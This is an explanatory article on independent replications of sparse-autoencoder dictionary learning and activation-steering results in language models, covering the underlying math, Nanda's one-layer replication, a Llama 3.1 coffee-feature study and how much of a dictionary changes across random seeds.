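# Independent replications of dictionary learning and steering results in language models

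## Features, steering and the kinds of replication

Dictionary learning takes the numbers that a large language model computes while it processes text and breaks them into parts that people can name. Steering alters those numbers while the model runs, which changes its output. Both techniques belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. A handful of papers from 2023 and 2024 made them popular. Other researchers have since repeated the experiments, run them on other models and added controls that the first papers lacked.

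A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward part, or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both parts add their results to the vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. The model converts the vector from the last layer into probabilities for the next token. The numbers it computes at any point along the way are called activations. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues worked partly with GPT-2-XL, whose residual stream holds 1,600 numbers per token. The residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open research model, holds 512.

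These numbers rarely stand for one thing each. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm when few concepts are present at once. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one concept is active, a simple decoder can read its value exactly. If all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, which is indistinguishable from none being active. Neurons that respond to several concepts do not by themselves prove the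 hypothesis, because two concepts with perpendicular directions also produce such neurons when those directions don't line up with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models really consist of concepts with their own directions. A "true feature" therefore means a variable that the model supposedly represents, and plain "feature" means a unit of a trained dictionary, whatever it turns out to track.

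### From activations to a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on stored activations while leaving the language model itself unchanged. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for every feature:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

E is a matrix and b a vector, both learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output f is the sparse code. It usually has many more entries than x, up to 256 times as many in the experiments of Bricken and colleagues, and most of them are zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

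x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here c is a constant offset and each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, scaled to length one. All the directions together form the dictionary. Training adjusts every learned number to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, grows with the size of the entries of f and so drives most of them to zero. The constant λ sets the weight of this penalty. Neither term measures whether a person can understand the features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, acknowledge that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability and that nobody knows the right balance between its two terms.

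In a toy example, the decoder has three directions in the plane, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The rows of E are the same directions, and b and c are zero. For the activation x = (2, 0.4), the encoder computes 2, −0.65 and −1.35, and ReLU turns these into the code (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns (2, 0). The squared error is 0.16, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2, for a loss of 0.36. Lowering the active value to 1.95 raises the squared error to 0.1625 but lowers the loss to 0.3575. Training with this penalty therefore leads the SAE to understate how active its features are, an effect called "shrinkage". Templeton and colleagues believed that shrinkage significantly harmed their dictionaries.

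Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder partly out of caution. Stronger algorithms for dictionary learning exist, but they might dig out structure that the language model itself has no means of reading, whereas an SAE closely resembles one of the model's own MLP layers. Later designs keep the general plan and change how the code becomes sparse:

- A ReLU SAE zeroes negative values and leaves the rest of the work to the L1 penalty.
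- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each token and zeroes all others.
- A BatchTopK SAE keeps the b × k largest values across a batch of b tokens, so a token can have more or fewer than k; after training, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) explains, one global threshold takes over this job.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature, passes larger values through unchanged and zeroes the rest, with a training penalty on the number of active features.
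- A Matryoshka SAE arranges its features in nested groups and requires each group to rebuild the activation alone, with a loss that *VFUSE* (2026) gives as a weighted sum of the groups' squared errors.

The nesting addresses a fault in which a specialised feature can take over some of the cases a general feature should cover. This happens because sparsity training favours using one active feature for a conjunction of two properties instead of two separate ones. In a Matryoshka SAE, the small first group must reconstruct the input without the specialised features in later groups, which encourages general features in the first group.

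Nearly every study of dictionaries reports L0 and explained variance. L0 is the average number of features active per token, and a lower value means a sparser code. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary's reconstruction captures. It equals one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the activations. Lowering L0 usually lowers explained variance, so a fair comparison of reconstruction quality needs dictionaries with similar L0. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries had an L0 below 300 and explained at least 65% of the variance.

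Automated interpretation is meant to measure whether features make sense. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used a procedure from OpenAI in which a language model reads texts on which a feature fires and writes a label for it. The model then predicts from the label alone how strongly the feature fires on other texts, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. Among the first five features of one of their dictionaries, the label about words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and a label about actions performed by a subject or object scored −0.11. A low score can result from either a muddled feature or a poor label. Shi and colleagues point out that a high score doesn't show whether the model being studied uses the feature.

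### Adding a vector and clamping a feature

The simplest steering operation adds a fixed vector to the activations at a chosen layer:

x′ = x + αv

The multiplier α sets the steering strength, and a negative value reverses the direction. Turner and colleagues obtained v from a single pair of prompts, for instance by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Each pair contained the same multiple-choice question, once with the answer letter that shows a behaviour and once with the letter that shows the opposite behaviour. The steering vector was the mean difference in activations at that letter, and the team added it at every position after the user's prompt.

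Clamping sets one SAE feature to a chosen value a. The dictionary's copy of an activation is never perfect, and running the model on the copy would disturb it even with no feature altered. Templeton and colleagues therefore split x into the copy x̂ and the leftover error x − x̂, changed the feature inside the copy, and put the error back:

x′ = x̂′ + (x − x̂)

Here x̂′ is the reconstruction with fᵢ set to a. The other terms cancel, leaving x′ = x + (a − fᵢ)dᵢ. In the toy example, clamping the inactive second feature to 3 moves the activation from (2, 0.4) to about (0.5, 3.0).

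Written this way, clamping is also an addition, but the amount added depends on how active the feature already was. Plain addition adds the same amount regardless. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this as one of plain addition's main limitations, because the same α can then produce different strengths of behaviour in different contexts.

Both operations involve choices that a replication has to match or deliberately vary. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, an open chat model from Meta. They also capped the multiplier α because large values degraded the text. Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position and typically tried values between −10 and 10 times the feature's observed maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced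 nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

### The claims of 2023 and 2024

The replications started from four claims in these papers, which were based on experiments with models that are small or old by 2026 standards.

1. SAEs find interpretable features. Bricken and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, trained SAEs on 8 billion activation samples from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons and studied one dictionary of 4,096 features in detail. Cunningham and colleagues worked with Pythia models of 70 and 410 million parameters. In automated interpretation their features beat the model's own coordinates, random directions and the directions from two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The advantage faded with depth: by layer 4 independent component analysis did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE offered minimal improvement.

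2. The method scales to production models. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. In random samples of 100 each, features from the smallest dictionary were more interpretable than neurons. In the largest, about 65% of the features were dead, meaning that they stayed silent on a sample of 10 million tokens.

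3. Features steer outputs in line with their labels. With a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge clamped to ten times its maximum, Claude's answers identified the model as the bridge. With a feature for code errors clamped high, the model produced an error message for correct code. The support for this claim consists of selected examples. Templeton and colleagues also took seven cases in which clamping had worked and built steering vectors from one or a few example texts for each; the vectors worked in two. That comparison favours clamping by its choice of cases, and the team conceded that vectors made from more data might do as well or better.

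4. Contrastive vectors steer behaviour. Turner and colleagues raised the share of GPT-2-XL completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% with a single vector. Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, among them refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and corrigibility (accepting correction). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83 on 50 test questions.

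The paper reporting that last result describes the effect as consistent across all the behaviours tested, but its own data include an exception. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the sycophancy vector at layer 13 lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60.

Some of the claims also go further than others. A good label describes when a feature fires, while successful steering shows that a change along a direction alters the output, often at strengths that never occur in normal operation. Shi and colleagues rank evidence about features on six levels, from statistical presence in the activations to an account that correctly predicts behaviour beyond the data used to develop it. Most of the early evidence falls below the highest level, and Templeton and colleagues said they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether their features captured the model's computations.

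### Four ways to repeat a study

Researchers have no shared terms for repeating each other's work. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a review of 34 differing definitions and describe two camps that swap the meanings of "reproducibility" and "replicability". The word "replicated" is also misleading. *Understanding Reproductions and Replications*, a handbook from the open-science training network FORRT, notes that everyday usage confuses the attempt with its outcome. It is clearer to name each kind of study by what the second team keeps and changes.

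| Kind | Kept | Changed | What a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Code, model and data | The people and their machines | The published numbers contain an error, or depend on chance or an unrecorded setting |
| Reimplementation | The claim under test | Code, or trained parts such as the dictionary | The result hangs on details of the first code or on one lucky training run |
| Transfer test | The method | Model, dataset or behaviour | The finding covers less ground than its wording suggested |
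| Re-analysis | Published models, dictionaries or data | Metric or control | The measurements may be right, but they do not support the conclusion |

The scheme overlaps with older ones. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on a reproducibility programme at the NeurIPS conference, sorts studies by whether the data and the analysis stay the same. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) reserves "replicability" for a different team that writes its own code. Interpretability research needs a further distinction because its results depend on a trained dictionary as well as the code. Two people can run identical code and get different dictionaries if they use different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Desai and colleagues cite an earlier case of variation between runs in machine learning, in which 16 identical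 training runs of LeNet5, a well-known small network, ended with accuracies from 8.6% to 99.0%.

Successfully rerunning the original code is weak evidence for a result, because the rerun repeats any bug in that code. It is still a sensible first step, though it can be surprisingly hard. Desai and colleagues describe an attempt to run the code of 601 computer systems papers. The attempt succeeded for 32.3% of the papers when time was short and the authors could not be reached, and for only 54.0% with ample time and an author available to help.

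Researchers disagree about how much a failed transfer test proves. In *The Meaning of Failed Replications*, the economist Michael Clemens (2015) complained that his field had no consensus on what replication means. He proposed reserving the word for studies so similar that they would give practically identical estimates if repeated countless times, as summarised in IZA's *a new definition for replications in social science*. Under this definition, a result that disappears in a new population is "not robust", a label without the stigma of a failed replication. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, instead define a replication as any study that would count as evidence about the earlier claim whatever its outcome.

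How much a failure in another model counts against a steering or SAE result depends on how broad the original claim was. If a vector that works on Llama 2 Chat has no effect in another model, the measurements on Llama 2 Chat still stand, but there is less support for a general claim that contrastive vectors control behaviour in language models. Desai and colleagues would generally let studies that change more of the experiment override those that change less. That rule fits the general claim much better than it fits the measurements on Llama 2 Chat.

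A replication is independent when nobody from the original team carried it out. *Scaling Monosemanticity* is therefore not an independent check on *Towards Monosemanticity*, because the two papers share many authors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* also shares an author with the Pythia study, whose first author was Hoagy Cunningham. Alexander Turner is an author on both steering-vector papers. The early literature therefore contains fewer separate teams than papers. Even an outside team is less independent if it reuses the original team's code or dictionaries, because it inherits any faults in them.

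The replications outsiders can attempt depend on their access to the model and code. Cunningham and colleagues published their code and used open models, so anyone can rerun most of their work, although the labels came from GPT-4, a closed model that OpenAI can change or withdraw. Templeton and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, which is proprietary. They withheld its size and left the units off some plots. Outsiders who can only send the model prompts cannot record or alter its activations, so they can neither rerun the work nor train a new dictionary on the same model. They can re-analyse whatever Anthropic released, or run transfer tests on open models. A successful transfer test extends the claim to new models, but a failed one is harder to interpret, because the cause could be the method, the smaller dictionary that an outside budget allows, or the difference between the models.

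## Rebuilding Anthropic's dictionaries on open models

The first replications of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came before anyone had a convincing result on a language model. Lee Sharkey, Beren Millidge and Dan Braun, of the AI company Conjecture, had tried the method on simulated data, where the researcher decides what the true features are and can check whether the SAE finds them. In 2023 other researchers repeated this part of the work with new code, which they published because Conjecture's code was proprietary. The main measure was the mean maximum cosine similarity, which is the average, over all the true features, of each feature's cosine similarity to the dictionary direction that matches it best. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

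Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai separately replicated the simulated results. The 2023 team planned to move on to small language models and to score the features with automated interpretability. Cunningham and colleagues did both later that year in their Pythia study, which Bricken and colleagues describe as the culmination of several interim reports. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model, so replicators could not use the original measure. They had to check instead whether features made sense to a reader, how often they fired and what happened when someone altered them.

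### A one-layer model with idle features

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, repeated Anthropic's one-layer experiment in 2023 with new code and an open model. The model had 2,048 MLP neurons, compared with 512 in Anthropic's. Nanda released the training code and the finished sparse autoencoders.

Nanda's replication supported the central claim, but the evidence was thin. Of the first eight features Nanda looked at, excluding those that hardly ever fired, six seemed interpretable. A sample that small is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 97%, and Nanda, who called the check unrigorous, had no comparison group. Anthropic's own evidence was stronger. In Bricken et al., one author scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and the paper considered a score above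 8 quite interpretable.

Nanda also confirmed that most features do not correspond to single neurons. The decoder direction was spread over many neurons for about 92% of the ordinary features, concentrated in a single neuron for about 4%, and concentrated in roughly ten neurons for another 4%.

Surprisingly, about 60% of the features in Nanda's dictionary fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, whereas in Anthropic's main run 4% of features were dead and 7% had ultra-low density. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Bricken and colleagues set their cutoff at one token in a million, a hundred times lower than Nanda's. Late in Nanda's training run, most of the rare features fired on roughly 30 to 100 tokens per million, so Anthropic's cutoff would have counted them as ordinary. Even so, firing rates fell into two clearly separate groups, and deleting the rare group lowered Nanda's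 reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%, so more than half of the dictionary contributed very little to reconstruction.

The idle features in this cluster had nearly identical encoder directions, which determine when the features fire. Of these directions, 97.5% had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average. The decoder directions varied widely. When Nanda trained a second SAE with a different seed, a similar cluster appeared, and the average encoder directions of the two clusters had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

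Nanda suspected that the difference from Anthropic's run came from resampling, which resets features that have stopped firing. Bricken and colleagues reset the encoder weights of such features to match data points that the SAE was representing badly, so each feature restarted with a useful direction. Nanda gave features new random weights every 120 million tokens if they fired on fewer than one token in 100,000. After about 1.6 billion tokens, these features began to fire slightly more often, which put them above the threshold, so they were no longer reset.

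A cruder resampling scheme could explain why so many features rarely fired, but not why they shared an encoder direction. Nanda tried to remove the cluster by forcing the SAE's weights to be perpendicular to that direction, but the new SAE formed another cluster along a different direction. A reader of Nanda's write-up suggested that the features were dying. The sparsity penalty dominates the encoder updates for a useless feature and makes the feature fire less, while nothing pulls the decoder directions together. This would explain why the features shared an encoder direction but not a decoder direction, but it also implies that they should fire less and less, and Nanda had seen them fire more. In a later run on the MLP output of a two-layer model, the same settings produced dead features but few ultra-rare ones. Nanda never worked out what the shared direction meant.

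The puzzle matters because researchers usually count recurrence across seeds in a feature's favour. Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer language model from a different seed and looked in its dictionary for counterparts to their best examples. Their feature for Arabic script had one whose activations correlated with it at 0.91, and their DNA feature had one at 0.92. They took such matches as a sign that features exist beyond a single model. Nanda's cluster came back just as reliably and had no meaning that anyone could find. Recurrence can therefore reflect a regularity in the activations, or in the training procedure, that has nothing to do with a concept. (How much of an entire dictionary recurs is a separate question.)

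### A coffee feature in place of the Golden Gate Bridge

Outside researchers cannot inspect Claude 3 Sonnet, so they must test Anthropic's larger study on another model. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. They took existing dictionaries from Llama Scope, a public collection with one 32,768-feature SAE for each of the model's 32 layers. They worked through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring and steering with public dictionaries, and used feature labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. The study tests whether Anthropic's results transfer to Llama, and it shares no authors with Anthropic's study, but it relies on dictionaries and labels made by others.

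The team first looked for a counterpart to the Golden Gate Bridge feature and chose feature 9463 in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". On a passage about a café, it fired on words such as "coffee" and "espresso" but not on "portafilter", "ristretto" or "crema". It also fired on the coffee terms in German and Japanese translations of the passage. Templeton and colleagues used a somewhat stricter check. They took the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, and in each language the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary.

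For specificity, Ronge and colleagues borrowed Anthropic's four-level scale and wrote four sentences for each level:

- Level 0 is irrelevant to coffee, for example a sentence about quantum fluctuations in a vacuum.
- Level 1 is vaguely related, for example people chatting in bistros before work.
- Level 2 is loosely related, for example someone choosing a macchiato over hot chocolate.
- Level 3 fits the label cleanly, for example a man sipping a cappuccino in a coffeehouse.

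Both the highest and the average activation rose from each level to the next. The test uses Anthropic's scale but starts from the label, whereas Templeton and colleagues started from about 1,000 cases in which a feature had fired and asked Claude 3 Opus how well each text fitted the label. Their procedure can catch a feature firing on unexpected text. Sixteen sentences written with the label in mind can show that a feature responds to coffee, but they are unlikely to reveal what else it responds to. In another test in the same paper, the coffee feature fired on the end of "Covfefe" and on the letters "ffe" in the middle of a nonsense string, so it seems to track spelling as well as meaning.

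Steering with the coffee feature also worked. Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the unsteered model continued with margaritas and mojitos. With the feature at a strength of +2, it wrote about drinking coffee black or with a little milk. To test negative steering, the team used a sentence about a part of the Swedish breakfast that comes mainly from Brazil. The unsteered model completed it with "100% Arabica coffee". With the feature at −2, it wrote "100% natural" and went on to vitamins and protein.

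Some features for more abstract concepts worked equally well. At a strength of 10, a feature for regret and mourning turned a cheerful sentence about summer into a complaint about having to take the children to the beach. At 15, a feature for lists made the model describe photosynthesis as a lettered list of pigments. Ronge and colleagues concluded that the basic results hold in an open model, in that some features match their labels and altering them can change the text accordingly.

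### How the steering coefficient works

What a strength of 2 means is less clear than it looks, because the paper gives two incompatible accounts. In the main text, Ronge and colleagues write that they take the SAE's output for the feature and add that same output multiplied by the coefficient c. In the notation used for clamping, where fᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ its direction, this gives

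x′ = x + c fᵢ dᵢ

In the appendix they write that the coefficient multiplies the feature vector itself, which gives

x′ = x + c dᵢ

Neither is the clamping that Templeton and colleagues used. Their chosen value was a multiple m of Mᵢ, the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data, which gives

x′ = x + (m Mᵢ − fᵢ) dᵢ

Suppose a feature's highest recorded activation is 8 and the setting is 2 for all three methods. If the feature has an activation of 0 on a token, clamping adds 16 units of its direction, the rule in the main text adds nothing, and the rule in the appendix adds 2. If its activation is already 3, the three methods add 13, 6 and 2 units, respectively.

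The appendix is very probably right. Under the rule in the main text, an inactive feature stays inactive at any strength, so it is hard to see how a feature for lists could reshape a sentence about photosynthesis. The appendix also matches the tool's documentation, Neuronpedia's *Steering*, where the default method adds the strength times the vector to the activations. The example request on that page uses the same seed (16) and temperature (0.5) as the study.

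If so, the study tested only plain addition along an SAE direction, not clamping. Its steering strengths are in raw activation units, while Anthropic's are multiples of each feature's maximum, so the two sets of values aren't directly comparable. Ronge and colleagues nevertheless compare their useful range with the one that Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024, when settings between −5 and 5 did little damage to a model's score on a test of general knowledge. They object that a steered model may keep its score simply because the feature has little effect on anything, which is a good objection regardless of the units.

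### Labels that miss

The paper's title comes from a failure involving feature 30028 in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee". The feature fires on the token "coff", so it responds to "coffins" as well as "coffeeshop", but it doesn't fire on the word "coffee", which is its own token. The team gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something. The unsteered model continued with "coffin", and steering the feature at a strength of −20 changed this to "casket".

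A feature labelled as being about Morocco responded to words such as "morsel" and "morals". Steering with it at +10 changed the model's example of a North African country from Algeria to Morocco, as the label would suggest. At +15, it made the model repeat the word "morning" after the opening "My day starts". Another feature in layer 18 was labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, but it fired on the word "exposure" in any sense, including the photographic one. With that feature at −10, the model avoided the word in a sentence about camera settings.

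Ronge and colleagues argue that such features undermine the approach, because the aim was to find human concepts and these are strings of letters. The evidence supports a narrower complaint, that some features were mislabelled. The feature that fires on the word "exposure" had the wrong label, but it is easy to understand, and its effect under steering matched what it fired on. Anthropic's dictionaries also contain many features tied to particular tokens. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred in one dictionary that respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. The coffin feature's label was partly right. At strengths of 10 to 30, the feature made the model write fluently about coffee, so the label described its effect on the output better than it described the inputs that activated it.

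Other labels were too vague to tell apart. Layer 18 has five features about coffee, and the team wrote ten words or phrases for each label, such as "Latte art" for café culture and "Caffeine capitalism" for cultural significance. They ran all fifty through the model and added up each feature's rescaled activations. If the labels captured real differences, each feature should score highest on the words and phrases written for its label.

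| Phrases written for | Score of that feature | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 3.38 (coffee-related experiences) |
| Coffee and related terms | 2.02 | 2.02 (the same feature) |
| Coffee-related experiences | 0.86 | 1.81 (cafés and coffee culture) |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 4.18 | 4.18 (the same feature) |
| Coffee and its cultural significance | 1.09 | 4.16 (coffee and related terms) |

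The right feature came first in two of five cases, compared with one expected by chance. Ronge and colleagues conclude that one cannot tell the features apart by their labels. That seems fair for three of the features, but the café feature stood out on café phrases. The test also depends on the team's idea of what each label implies, and it is not obvious that a feature for coffee's cultural significance should fire on "Espresso diplomacy".

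Templeton and colleagues had described a benign version of this overlap, which they call feature splitting. Their smallest dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven, each covering something more specific. The coffee features may have split in the same way, with labels that omit the differences between them. One omitted difference is context, which a user choosing a feature from a list of labels cannot see. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" doesn't fire on the word "coffee" alone but does fire after "cup of" or "drank", even if the drink is poison. A coffee feature in layer 17 fires on "Africa" in "coffee from Africa" but not in "zebras from Africa". Feature 9463 fires on "coffee" in any context.

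### Sensitivity to strength and layer

Llama Scope has more than 150 features whose labels mention coffee. Three of them, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have the same label, "references to coffee". Ronge and colleagues steered the model with each of the three at a range of strengths, always using the prompt "My favorite drink is".

| Strength | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mojitos, then coffee drinks | Mojitos | Mojitos |
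| 5 | "Coffee" repeated in broken text | Fluent text about coffee | Mojitos |
| 10 | Broken text | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | Broken text | Broken text | Fluent text about coffee |
| 50 | Broken text | Broken text | Broken text |

The team's general impression was that steering works best in the middle layers, causes chaos in early ones and has little influence in late ones. The units used for steering strength explain at least part of this pattern. Ronge and colleagues observed that the activations of coffee features grow with depth. If the tool adds a fixed amount, a strength of 5 is a much bigger disturbance in layer 6 than in layer 29, relative to the feature's normal activation. The layer 29 feature needed a higher strength to have an effect, and it then kept the text fluent over a wider range of strengths than either of the other features. Measuring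 strength in multiples of each feature's maximum activation, as Anthropic did, might have shown smaller differences between layers.

Features within a single layer also needed different strengths. In layer 18, three of the five coffee features brought up coffee at a strength of 2, and a fourth did so only at 5. The fifth, for wine and coffee, made the model choose cold water at 5 and wine at 10. This agrees with Templeton and colleagues, who found that the strength needed for an interesting effect varied from feature to feature.

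Ronge and colleagues put more weight on cases in which a small change in strength sent the text somewhere unexpected:

- At a strength of 1, a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and tennis appeared only at 2.
- A feature about coffee and health made the favourite drink coffee at 5 but hot tea at 6, and at 8 the text began to break down.
- A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from the hummingbird to the American robin at 2, 5 and 10, and never to the pigeon.

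The first two cases are weak evidence, since the paper shows only one 70-token continuation for each setting. At a temperature of 0.5 the model still picks its words partly at random, and any small disturbance can change which likely word it picks. Even without steering, the paper prints two different continuations of "My favorite drink is", one about mojito recipes and one about memories of drinking mojitos with friends, although the team reports using one fixed seed throughout. The switch from baseball to soccer may therefore have nothing to do with tennis. Testing this would take dozens of continuations per setting and a comparison with random directions of the same length. The pigeon result is harder to dismiss because it stayed the same at three strengths.

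### Faults of the method and faults of these dictionaries

Llama Scope has about a million features over its 32 layers. Ronge and colleagues ran a list of coffee terms through every feature with "coffee" in its label, but they examined only a few dozen features closely. They say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue that a few easily found failures are already a cause for concern if a method is meant for safety-critical uses. This is a sound argument against relying on any feature because of its label. But they don't estimate what proportion of features fail, which is the same gap they criticize in published work.

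The failures also don't contradict what Anthropic's researchers said about their showcase features. Bricken and colleagues called theirs cherry-picked, and Templeton and colleagues wrote that their four main examples were not meant to be representative. Both teams based their broader claims on larger samples. Their main claim was that features are more interpretable than neurons, and Ronge and colleagues did not test neurons. Bricken and colleagues also called their features quite interpretable in absolute terms. The mislabelled features are relevant to that claim, but a few selected cases cannot settle it.

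Some of these problems may be specific to Llama Scope. The team found features that fire on more than 90% of tokens, including one labelled as a climate change feature that fires on almost 97%. They also found features that respond far more strongly to the marker at the start of every text than to any word. Templeton and colleagues report many dead features but do not discuss features that are almost always active, so it is unclear whether their dictionaries had any.

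Anthropic's largest dictionary was also much bigger, with about 12 million live features for one layer, against fewer than 33,000 per layer in Llama Scope. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept had an even chance of getting its own feature when its frequency in the data was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. If the same rule held for Llama Scope, concepts rarer than about one in 30,000 words would mostly share a feature or have none. "Pigeons and airborne topics" could be one such shared feature. A larger dictionary might well have a separate feature for pigeons, but it could also split coffee into even more features that are hard to tell apart.

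The model and the layers differ as well. Llama 3.1 8B is a base model, which only continues text, whereas Claude 3 Sonnet had been trained to act as an assistant. The study therefore could not check the best-known demonstration, in which Claude identified itself as the bridge. The coffin feature is in layer 29 of 32, while Anthropic studied only the middle of its model. The exposure, Morocco and pigeon features and the five coffee look-alikes are all in layer 18, nearer the middle, so they test Anthropic's claims more closely.

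One weakness clearly comes from the method, because it also appears in Anthropic's data. The labels are based on the texts on which a feature fires, but how strongly a feature fires is only weakly related to how much it affects the output. Templeton and colleagues tested this on two prompts by switching off one feature at a time (ablation) and recording how the model's prediction changed. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.12 with the feature's activation, but about 0.81 with attribution, an estimate of the feature's influence on the output that takes less compute than ablation. Better labels for the same activating texts would fix the problem with the exposure feature, but they would still not show how much a feature affects the output.

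Ronge and colleagues cite these correlations to argue that researchers should focus less on what a feature represents and more on what changes when someone manipulates it. They compare this to drug approval, where regulators require evidence of benefits and side effects across many patients but not a full account of the mechanism. Their own steering results fall short of that standard because they are closer to case reports than to a trial.

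## How much of a dictionary changes with the random seed

Anthropic's features for Arabic script and DNA had close counterparts in a second dictionary, but the researchers had picked them as good examples. A harder test is to search for every feature of one dictionary in another trained with a different seed. This is about the smallest change a reimplementation could make, since the code, language model and training data stay the same and only the SAE's random starting weights differ. If an SAE finds the language model's own features, most of them should appear in both dictionaries.

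### Pairing the features of two dictionaries

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run need not correspond to feature 12 in another. Researchers instead match features by the cosine similarity of their directions. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are almost perpendicular. With 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given one has a cosine similarity of about 0.15. Most studies call a feature shared if its cosine similarity with its counterpart is at least 0.7, which is far above chance but still allows an angle of about 46 degrees.

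The count also depends on how features find their partners. Suppose one dictionary has features a, b and c, the other has features 1, 2 and 3, and the cosine similarities are these:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| b | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| c | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.74 |

Best-match counting pairs each feature with the most similar feature in the other dictionary. Feature a matches feature 1, while b and c both match feature 3. All three similarities exceed 0.7, so the count is 3 of 3. Starting from the other dictionary, the count is 2 of 3, because feature 2's best match has a similarity of only 0.60.

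One-to-one matching allows each feature only one partner. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. In this example, it pairs a with 1, b with 2 and c with 3, for a total of 2.29. Pairing b with 3 instead would leave c with 2 and lower the total to 2.10. Only the pairs a–1 and c–3 pass the threshold, so 2 of the 3 features count as matched.

In real dictionaries, the choice has mattered less than the example suggests, because most features have distinct nearest neighbours. The threshold and the choice between encoder and decoder directions can matter more.

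### Two seeds, 42% in common

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the test at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 features on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched features between seeds with the Hungarian algorithm, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. A feature counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. SAEs trained from two different seeds shared 42% of their features.

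The matched pairs fell into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low. An earlier EleutherAI blog post explains that a threshold of 0.7 excludes over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder matchings disagree. The post put the shared fraction at 53% for what appears to be the same experiment. The later version in the ICLR proceedings, Paulo and Belrose (2026), keeps the 42% without explaining the difference, so the exact figure deserves little weight.

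For a dictionary of 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across seeds. The Llama experiment differed from the Pythia one in model, dictionary size and training text, so the drop can't be attributed to the bigger model alone. Within Pythia-160M, wider dictionaries overlapped less. Overlap was roughly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one. MLP dictionaries overlapped more than residual-stream ones in GPT-2 but not in Pythia.

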